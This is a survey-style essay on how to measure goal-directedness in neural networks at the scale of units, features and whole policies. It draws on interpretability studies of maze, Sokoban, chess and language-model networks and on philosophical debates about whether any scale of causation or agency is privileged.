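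| Whole policy | The action | An outcome in the environment | How well pursuit of that outcome predicts the actions |

### A made-up network with two hidden units

A small invented network shows how much these decisions matter. Its input s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network earns a reward of 1 if its action equals s. The first hidden unit, h1, is a random bit that doesn't depend on s. The second, h2 = h1 XOR s, equals s if h1 is 0 and the opposite of s if h1 is 1. The action is h1 XOR h2, which reverses any flip, so it always equals s.

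For the goal of earning the reward, MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts choices, gives these scores:

| What the observer scores | What counts as its situation | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | s | 0 |
| h2 | s | 0 |
| h2 | s and h1 | 0.69 |
| h1 and h2 as one joint choice | s | 0.69 |
| Whole policy | s | 0.69 |

The whole policy always picks the one rewarded action out of two, so it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The unit h1 scores 0 because the action equals s whatever h1 is. The score for h2 depends on whether the observer counts h1 as part of h2's situation. If the observer records both s and h1, only one output earns the reward and h2 always produces it, so h2 also scores ln 2. If the observer records only s, h2 is 0 or 1 equally often and neither output is more likely to earn the reward, so h2 scores 0.

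Scoring the two units together gives the same result as scoring the whole policy. For each value of s, two of the four combinations of h1 and h2 earn the reward, and the network produces each of those two half the time, so the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = ln 2. Each action comes from exactly two combinations, so the chance baseline is the same at both grains.

The score for h1 also holds only if h2 can respond. If an experimenter changes h1 and lets the network recalculate h2, the action stays the same, but if h2 is held fixed, the action flips.

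Neither unit alone carries any information about s, but the pair determines it, and the feature that represents s is their XOR. A researcher might look for this feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal values. A linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of those values, can get at most three of the four combinations right.

A network that copied s straight to its action would have the same whole-policy score but none of this internal structure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system behaviourally goal-directed if a goal predicts its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if its internals divide into a represented goal and a process that optimizes it. The post conjectures that the first property implies the second, given assumptions such as a complicated enough goal and a diverse enough environment.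 The two-unit network is much too simple to test this conjecture.

### Units that learn as agents

*Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2019) traces the idea of treating a single unit as an agent to Klopf, who suggested in 1982 that modelling biological neurons as "hedonistic", seeking excitation and avoiding inhibition, could explain conditioning. Thomas proposed a version for reinforcement learning in 2011. In a coagent network, each unit is its own learning agent, called a conjugate agent, or coagent. Every unit receives the whole network's reward, and the other units are part of its environment.

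Each unit draws its output at random from probabilities that its own parameters determine. A simple learning rule then raises the probability of outputs that high rewards followed. A unit needs no information about how the other units work to apply this rule. One might expect a crowd of such learners to get in one another's way, but the coagent policy gradient theorem shows that their separate updates add up to the right update for the network:

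∇J(θ) = [Δ₁(θ₁), Δ₂(θ₂), …, Δₘ(θₘ)]

J is the expected total reward, θ is the list of the network's parameters, and ∇J(θ) is the change in them that raises J fastest. Δᵢ is the average update that unit i would make if it learned using only its own inputs and outputs and the shared reward.

The proof treats the units before and after a given unit as part of its environment. The earlier units help produce its inputs, and the later ones turn its output into an action. This leaves the unit with an ordinary decision problem. It receives the network's rewards, so its expected total reward is also J. Its update therefore follows the gradient of J with respect to its own parameters, which is one component of ∇J(θ). Kostas and colleagues found that Thomas and Barto's 2011 proof covered only two units and did not show that this smaller problem matches what a unit actually faces. They supplied the general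 proof.

The theorem requires that units have random outputs, that they share no parameters, and that their updates are unbiased estimates made while θ stays fixed. With suitably shrinking step sizes and some technical assumptions, J then converges to a finite value and its gradient converges to zero, which guarantees a local optimum at best. The network can contain loops, and its units can run at different rates. A unit that skips a time step repeats its last output.

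In the made-up network, suppose h2 equals h1 XOR s with probability q. The expected reward is then q whatever h1 does, so the average update for h1 is zero, while the update for h2 raises q. The theory defines a unit's situation as the state of the environment together with the outputs of earlier units, so h2's situation includes h1's output and h2 scores 0.69. The unit h1 is also a learning agent with the reward as its objective, but it scores 0. Learning from a reward is therefore not enough to make a unit goal-directed towards that reward in the sense that MEG measures.

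The same theorem applies whether a network is divided into thousands of small units or three large ones, so it gives no reason to treat the single neuron as the natural scale. Kostas and colleagues point out that a unit can itself be a deep network. They describe the option-critic, a well-known design for learning skills, as a network of three units. One decides when to end a skill, another which skill to use next, and the third what action to take.

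Most trained networks fall outside it unless one treats the entire network as a single unit, because their internal units aren't random and backpropagation adjusts all the weights at once. Shared parameters are another obstacle. *Coagent Networks (2023)* notes that earlier theory did not cover them in networks whose units run at different rates. The game-playing networks described below all share weights, because they are convolutional or process every square of a board with the same weights.

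### Effective information in a layer

EI can also be used to compare single connections with whole layers. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured EI from one layer of a neural network to the next in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. Because the units' values are continuous, they divided each unit's range into bins.

With a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, the EI of a single connection peaks at a weight of about 2.72. Stronger connections are less informative because most inputs push the output to one of its limits. Marrow and colleagues then trained small networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits. The EI changed most while the networks' errors were falling fastest, and it was nearly flat once the networks were only overfitting their training examples.

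To measure the effects that units have only in combination, they also subtracted the summed EI of the single connections from the EI of the whole layer. The digit networks developed more of these joint effects than the iris networks. In the made-up network, all of the EI is joint, since randomizing h1 and h2 together gives 1 bit about the action and each connection by itself gives none.

This result would be the same if the network earned its reward whatever action it took, but MEG would fall to 0. Marrow and colleagues did not group units into larger ones, so their work does not show whether a coarser description of a layer would score higher.

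### Channels that track the cheese

The clearest early example of a goal at the level of features comes from a real version of the mouse and its cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

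About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They tested these 11 by replacing the activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information.

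Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored this steering by the average probability of each move on the direct path to the target. On 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they did not find.

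Changing one activation can redirect the network, but its representation of the goal is spread over at least 11 channels. Cheese is only one of the things the network heads for. Across 5,000 mazes, three simple distances correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Scoring the whole policy on cheese alone would count every trip to the corner as evidence against goal-directedness, but the channels show that cheese is a target even though the network often ignores it. Mini and colleagues did not identify the corresponding circuit for the corner.

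### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game without a model of how the board changes. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

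Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one and added the probes' directions to the network's activations to make it take the long route. In the third layer, this succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of a similar size. The gap was smaller in the first layer, where editing a box's route worked in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random directions.

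The probes combine 32 channels at each square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a finer description in a network of the same design, where single channels have readable meanings such as "a box on this square will go right". They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

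Editing the channels directly also steered the network at least as well as editing along probe directions. Editing the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the corresponding probes. For the player's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low figures for the player to cases where the player was pushing a box, when those channels have no effect.

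The finer description also explains how the plan grows. Some weights between channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and obstacles send a negative signal back along the path. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

In this network, a channel holds a local prediction, all the plan channels together hold a route, and the whole policy solves the puzzle. These three scales improve together. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate. During the first 50 million training steps, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time its plans became decodable. But no single channel has the goal "all boxes on targets", so a score for one channel would need a different goal from the policy's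 score.

### A chess network that finds the move and doesn't play it

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine whose neural network can choose moves without search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network represents moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the seventh is only faintly readable. He also found evidence that it considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that one of two winning lines depended on, the network often switched to the other.

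The parts responsible vary with the type of position, so an observer looking for "the planning unit" would get a different answer for each type. For example, one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, had a large effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, but a much smaller effect in other kinds of puzzle.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a conflict between grains in the same chess network. They found the move the network would play at each layer by switching off what the later layers add. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and the future moves of the winning line affected its calculation. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet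 move, one that makes no capture and gives no check. When they steered the activations against a preference for safe play, they recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network's two outputs, its move probabilities and its estimate of the chance of winning, also conflict. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

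The network would lose marks on every one of these puzzles under a behavioural score for winning, even though it had found the solution. But the earlier layers are not better players overall. The policy read out just before the last layer had a chess rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network, so the last layer's changes help much more often than they hurt.

Behavioural tests can also reveal the missed ability. Sandmann and colleagues used one to select their puzzles, including a puzzle only if the full network preferred every later winning move once the first had been played for it. Everitt and colleagues' score likewise uses only behaviour, estimating an agent's abilities from its performance on smaller tasks.

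### Classifying networks by their activations

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a general measure of goal-directedness that a probe might be able to detect without a goal being specified first. The measure compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. A more demanding version uses sparse reward functions, which give almost no reward except in a few states, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

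If both methods are equally likely in advance, a classifier that predicts which method produced a policy also gives the score. If it assigns an 80% probability to the policy having come from a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Xu and Rivera tested this on small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, because policies optimized for a reward do this less often.

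For language models, they used an analogue of sparse rewards. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B on arithmetic problems, with a training signal from either one random token per example or all tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell these versions apart by their activations and applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

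The classifier detected how the models had been trained across two datasets. This is evidence of goal-directedness only if a training signal on few tokens is analogous to a goal that requires foresight, and Xu and Rivera present no independent evidence for that analogy in language models. A model trained on one token to solve arithmetic could receive the same score as a model trained on one token to get it wrong.

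Rajcic and Søgaard argue that their objection about telling a goal from a more detailed version of it applies to such probes too. They also argue that the same goal can take many different internal forms. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

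The experiment is weaker than the argument because Xu and Rivera used activations and compared versions of a single pretrained model, which are likely to be much more alike inside than networks trained separately. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plan channels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, so some goals have a recurring internal form, at least within one design.

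The problem of granularity is harder to answer. The Sokoban probes identify particular plans, but only in the five categories that Bush and colleagues gave them: up, down, left, right and never. Those categories can't distinguish a network trying to fill a particular target from one trying to fill any target. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow. Experiments that only move the cheese, like those on the maze network, can't show whether the channels track cheese or something yellow.

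### A language model's moves and its internal map

Arghal and colleagues scored the language model GPT-OSS-20B's moves through grids written out as text, and compared this behaviour with the model's features. The share of optimal moves fell as grids became larger or had more walls. It did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped its start and goal, so the model's success did not depend on superficial details of the layout.

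They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began writing its reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, so most of this information can't be recovered with a weighted sum of the activations. The decoded maps were blurry. They usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions and often missed walls.

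This allowed Arghal and colleagues to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

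On average, 57.9% of the mistakes were good moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of those matches must be luck. If the decoded map always made exactly one of three wrong moves look best, a random mistake would match it a third of the time. The match rate in the most maze-like grids was 37.4%, not much higher.

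A bigger difficulty is that, at every size in the table, the model's moves fit the decoded map slightly or clearly worse than they fit the true grid. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from reducing a blurry map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates can make more moves count as optimal, even if the map is wrong. The model can also use the written grid again while it reasons, so the map decoded from before the reasoning may not be the one it uses.

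The reasoning changes what a probe can find. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. A probe for the model's upcoming moves predicted the first one correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. But it predicted the first five moves better from the activations before reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

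Evidence that these features cause the behaviour is much weaker than in the Sokoban network. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing one layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. The made-up network shows one way this can happen, since changing h1 alone does nothing when h2 can compensate.

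The probe's categories also limit the comparison. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The map probe had categories for the model, the goal, walls, open squares and padding, but none for a key. The behaviour suggests a second, weaker goal, but the decoded maps cannot show whether the model had one.

None of these studies applies the same measure of goal-directedness to the units, features and whole policy of one network. Arghal and colleagues come closest, but they use different measures for behaviour and activations, and they do not score single neurons. The coagent theorem covers both units and whole networks, but it gives the direction in which each should learn and does not measure how goal-directed either is.

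## Whether any scale is privileged

A network can get different goal-directedness scores for its units, its features and its whole policy, and a mouse can get different scores when the same actions are listed in two ways. Some researchers hold that each system has a single privileged scale, and others that several scales count at once. Some think any verdict on agency depends on choices the observer has already made, and others think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively at any scale.

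### A single scale with the highest score

The case for a single scale rests on not counting causes twice. When someone stands up, an observer can name the cause as a decision, the firing of certain neurons or the movement of ions across membranes. If each were a complete cause, standing up would have as many complete causes as there are ways to describe the brain. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument, and the usual conclusion is that only the finest level has causal power. Hoel explains that his 2013 theory still let one level exclude the others, but that level was the one with the highest EI, which may be a macro level.

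Proponents of integrated information theory reason in the same way about Φ. In an example from *Only what exists can cause*, the units of a conscious entity are minicolumns, groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons. Single neurons and larger brain regions in the same tissue then can't also be units, because that would count the tissue's causal power again "for free".

An experimenter can also use a peak to choose the scale at which to intervene. According to *A Law of Emergence* (2025), EI peaks at an intermediate scale in systems with local interactions. Very fine variables respond noisily to interventions, and very coarse ones are predictable but hardly respond. The paper calls its measure "experimenter-centric" and describes the peak as the scale at which an outside observer can best access the causal structure. This is a weaker claim than saying that causation happens only at that scale.

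One problem for this position is that the scale with the highest score depends on the measure. When Mayner and colleagues revised Φ, the highest score in some systems moved from the macro level back to the micro level. Another problem is that the highest-scoring scale can omit causal detail. In the modified four-state chain, the grouping with the highest EI hides the fact that only state 3 can lead to state 4, yet under the 2013 theory the micro description would have no causal role.

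The worry about double counting also has a simpler answer. If a crowd of 200 people breaks a fence, "the crowd broke it" and "these 200 people broke it" describe one cause in two ways, so neither has to exclude the other.

### Several scales at once

Jansma and Hoel reject both reductionism and the relativist claim that complex systems have no privileged level of causation. They argue that reductionism implies every science except microphysics studies things that cause nothing, and that relativism can't explain why machine code is a better guide to a computer than an average over random bits of its transistors. They instead keep every scale that adds to the causal primitives (CP) score of the finer scales beneath it. They think human freedom requires the psychological scale to be one of the brain's contributing scales, and warn that brain implants could disrupt this.

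This position fits the way scientists work, since few neuroscientists think that studying brain regions means denying that neurons matter. Its weakness is that the list of contributing scales depends on the micro description the observer starts with. In the four-state chain, 5 of the 15 partitions contribute. If the chain has seven interchangeable states instead of three, 877 of its 4,140 partitions contribute, and the micro level's contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.18. But all 877 preserve the same fact about the present, which is whether the system is in the state that never changes.

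One could count descriptions as the same scale if they carry the same information about the future. The four-state chain would then have only one contributing scale, but other systems would still have several. In Rosas and colleagues' example of a walker on a network, the walker's exact node and its current community support different forecasts.

### The baseline dilemma

Both positions need a measure on which a coarse description can score higher than a fine one. Such measures usually start from a baseline, such as a system set to random states or an animal choosing at random. An observer who moves to a coarser grain can either derive the baseline from the fine level or define a new one at the coarse level.

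If the observer carries the fine-scale distribution up to the coarse scale, as Aaronson says they should, the data-processing inequality applies and no coarse description can score higher than the finest one. Under the same condition, merging actions can't raise the MEG score either.

The observer must also choose a baseline distribution over the fine-grained states. One option is the long-run frequency of each state, but Comolatti and Hoel point out that a system that settles into a fixed state would then count as having no causation. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its long-run position never varies and the mutual information is zero at every scale.

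Resetting the baseline means making all the categories at each level equally likely. Coarser levels can then score higher than finer ones, but the score depends on how many categories the observer drew. Suppose a heater is on exactly when the temperature outside is below 20°C. If the observer's two categories are "below 20" and "20 or above", the reading carries 1 bit of information about whether the heater is on. If the observer splits the warm category at 25°C, the probability of "below 20" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the information falls to 0.92 bits, although neither the heater nor the weather has changed.

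If each level is instead given the baseline that suits it best, the macro level carries at most as much information as the micro level, because any way of setting macro states is also a way of setting micro states.

Normalised measures such as CP avoid the dilemma because their divisor shrinks as categories merge, so a coarse description can score higher than a finer one even without a reset. But the score then partly reflects how few categories a description uses, and it can rise even when merging discards useful information, as in the two-block example.

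Φ can be higher at a coarser scale because it measures what a system loses when cut at its weakest point, and the data-processing inequality does not limit that loss. A finer description can carry more information in total and still lose less from that cut. Calculating Φ requires extra rules about which groups of parts count as units and which cuts to consider. It also uses uniform probabilities, which Hoel notes integrated information theory justifies by taking the system's own perspective. That justification requires accepting the theory's postulates about consciousness.

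A macro description with higher Φ than the micro description may still pick out the same entity. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), the study of the block-catching animat, reports that the three macro elements and their 43 gates were each a maximum of Φ and had the same border with the environment, although Φ was higher for the macro elements.

### Agency relative to a frame

The third position concerns agency itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a standard account of agency with four conditions. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

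| Condition | What it requires | What the observer has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs |
| Source of action | The system's actions originate within it | Which causal variables to include |
| Normativity | The system has goals that regulate what it does | What makes a goal meaningful instead of trivial |
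| Adaptivity | The system steers its outputs in response to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

The choice of boundary is separate from the choice of grain, but the other three often involve grain. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that adding or removing a causal variable can change which part of a model counts as an agent. Merging two variables into one removes a variable in this way.

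They argue that every system with outputs can look goal-directed. A rock may have the goal of rolling downhill, or of looking like a rock to everyone who sees it. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such cases, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or the maximum-entropy assumption that MEG uses.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. If a policy maps each situation to one action, one observer can call it adaptive because its action changes with the situation, and another can call it fixed because it always responds to the same situation in the same way. The time grain can determine which description fits. For example, a thermostat responds to the room from minute to minute but follows one unchanging rule over a year.

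Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work. They make a convincing case that these choices are unavoidable, but a weaker case that they are arbitrary, because they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that one might rank frames by how well they predict or explain, and if such a ranking exists, the choice isn't arbitrary.

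López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) raise a different objection, from biology, in *A Matter of Time*. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state after a disturbance. If a system counts as an agent whenever an observer can identify its preferred state, the word no longer separates norms that a system generates from functions that a user gives it. A cell produces and repairs the parts that keep it going, while a thermostat's target comes from whoever set the dial. This difference is real, but an observer must still choose a grain to find it. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the causal role of a biological structure can change with the scale and with what one is trying to explain.

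### A proposed objective condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. Agency could then no longer be an objective feature of anything. They propose a condition that any agent must meet, based on how a system processes information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems remember past inputs but combine them by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done:

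R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I is the input, R is the response, ε is random error, T is the rule that turns inputs into responses, and G updates the rule after each response. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent.

They simulated a thermostatic switch as an example of Class I, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received) as an example of Class II, and a memristor that also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity as an example of Class III. To look for adaptation, they fed in a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated how strongly the output followed the input in a sliding window of about four seconds. The ordinary memristor's response soon settled at a constant strength, but the self-adjusting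 memristor's response grew markedly stronger after about 30 to 40 seconds.

The measurement is objective, but the classification depends on how the device is described. The ordinary memristor's resistance also changes with its history, and Kagan and colleagues place it in Class II because the equations for that change are fixed. The equations by which the other memristor adjusts its sensitivity are fixed too. The device is a Class II system with a larger memory if an observer treats the sensitivity as part of its internal state, and a Class III system if the observer treats it as part of the rule. Thermostats also appear in two classes, with simple on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or off using feedback, in Class II. The condition therefore depends on a choice much like the one Abel and colleagues describe for adaptivity.

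### Winning, or winning by a margin

Rajcic and Søgaard hold the most sceptical position. A tennis player may aim to win a match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within a certain number of minutes, and researchers can always add another condition. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal states provide a general way to tell which of these goals a system has. A score therefore measures how well a formal model fits a system, not how goal-directed the system is in itself.

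Experiments can still distinguish particular goals. Suppose a player late in a match can play safe or attack. Playing safe gives a 90% chance of winning and a 20% chance of winning by a wide margin, while attacking gives 80% and 50%. A player who always plays safe has a MEG of 0.69 nats for winning and, with the optional minus sign for doing worse than random, −0.69 for winning by a wide margin. If attacking gave the better chance of both, a player who always attacked would score 0.69 for both goals, and an observer couldn't tell the goals apart. Whether an observer can distinguish two goals depends partly on which situations they have seen.

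This doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because playing safe also fits the goal of winning without getting tired. Another experiment could test for that goal, but no series of experiments can test every possible refinement of a goal. Observers can rule out the goals they think of, but they can't prove that the one that remains is the exact goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that measures such as MEG depend on a model with a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one that moves away from it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing its rival. The move would be evidence against the goal under a model without the rival, but might be evidence for it under a model that includes the rival. The score therefore depends on the model, but the two models need not be equally good. If the mouse moves away only when the rival is watching, the model that includes the rival predicts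 its moves better, whatever the observer prefers.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating agents in realistic settings and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without assuming any goals. Researchers would still have to choose a grain, because someone must decide what the simulation records and how long a behaviour must last to count as persistent. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

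### Relative to a frame, but not arbitrary

Answers to questions about grain depend on what the observer is asking, which interventions are allowed and how much error is tolerated, but once these are fixed, the answers aren't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but it has a correct value in each case.

In the modified four-state chain, states 1 and 2 always lead to state 1, state 3 leads to state 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. Suppose we want to know how likely the system is to be in state 4 after a given number of steps. The macro model groups states 1, 2 and 3, and predicts that the group leads to state 4 with probability 1/12 at each step.

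| Steps ahead | States the experimenter may set | Tolerated error | Largest error | Does the grouping pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0.2 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 1 | Any | 0.1 | 0.17 | No |
| 1 | 1, 2 or 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 20 | Any | 0.2 | 0.82 | No |

The error in the last row is large because a system that starts in state 1 or 2 never reaches state 4, while the macro model gives it an 82% chance of being there after 20 steps. The answer differs between rows, but within a row it doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Grouping only states 1 and 2 would pass every time, with no error. Similarly, a mouse's MEG for four actions and its MEG for two are correct answers to different questions.

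Once the modeller has fixed the maps between the two models, Jørgensen and colleagues' abstraction test also gives a definite result, and their theorem can rule out some collective agents.

Work on interpreting systems as reasoners makes the same distinction. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it. The interpretation assigns beliefs to the system's physical states, and the system must act optimally under that interpretation in a decision problem whose full state it can't see. The observer can't choose these beliefs freely, because they must change as Bayes' theorem requires when new evidence arrives.

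Suppose a device counts heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. One observer may interpret the count as the belief of a reasoner who started with no opinion about the coin, and another as the belief of a reasoner who started out expecting it to be roughly fair. Both interpretations are consistent with Bayes' theorem. But no interpretation consistent with the theorem makes the device certain that the coin is fair after three heads and certain that it is biased after four, because a reasoner who is certain that the coin is fair stays certain after another head.

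*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) argues that whether an interpretation is consistent has a definite answer, but that the system's dynamics alone can't determine which consistent interpretation is "correct". *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that treating a system as an agent is optional, and that there are in general many ways to do it. Dewhurst cites the philosopher Holly Andersen's similar view that real patterns are objective, even though people with different interests divide the world into different patterns.

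Grouping two states whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that follows requires fewer of these choices. Under this rule, the four-state chain becomes A and B, regardless of how often anyone sets each state. The result is the same with 99 interchangeable states instead of three. In the chain that runs in a loop, every state stays separate. Of the scales in these examples, this one comes closest to being determined by the system itself, but it is privileged for prediction, not for agency, because neither chain pursues a goal. With real data, no two states have exactly the same measured probabilities, so a researcher would have to decide how large a difference to ignore.
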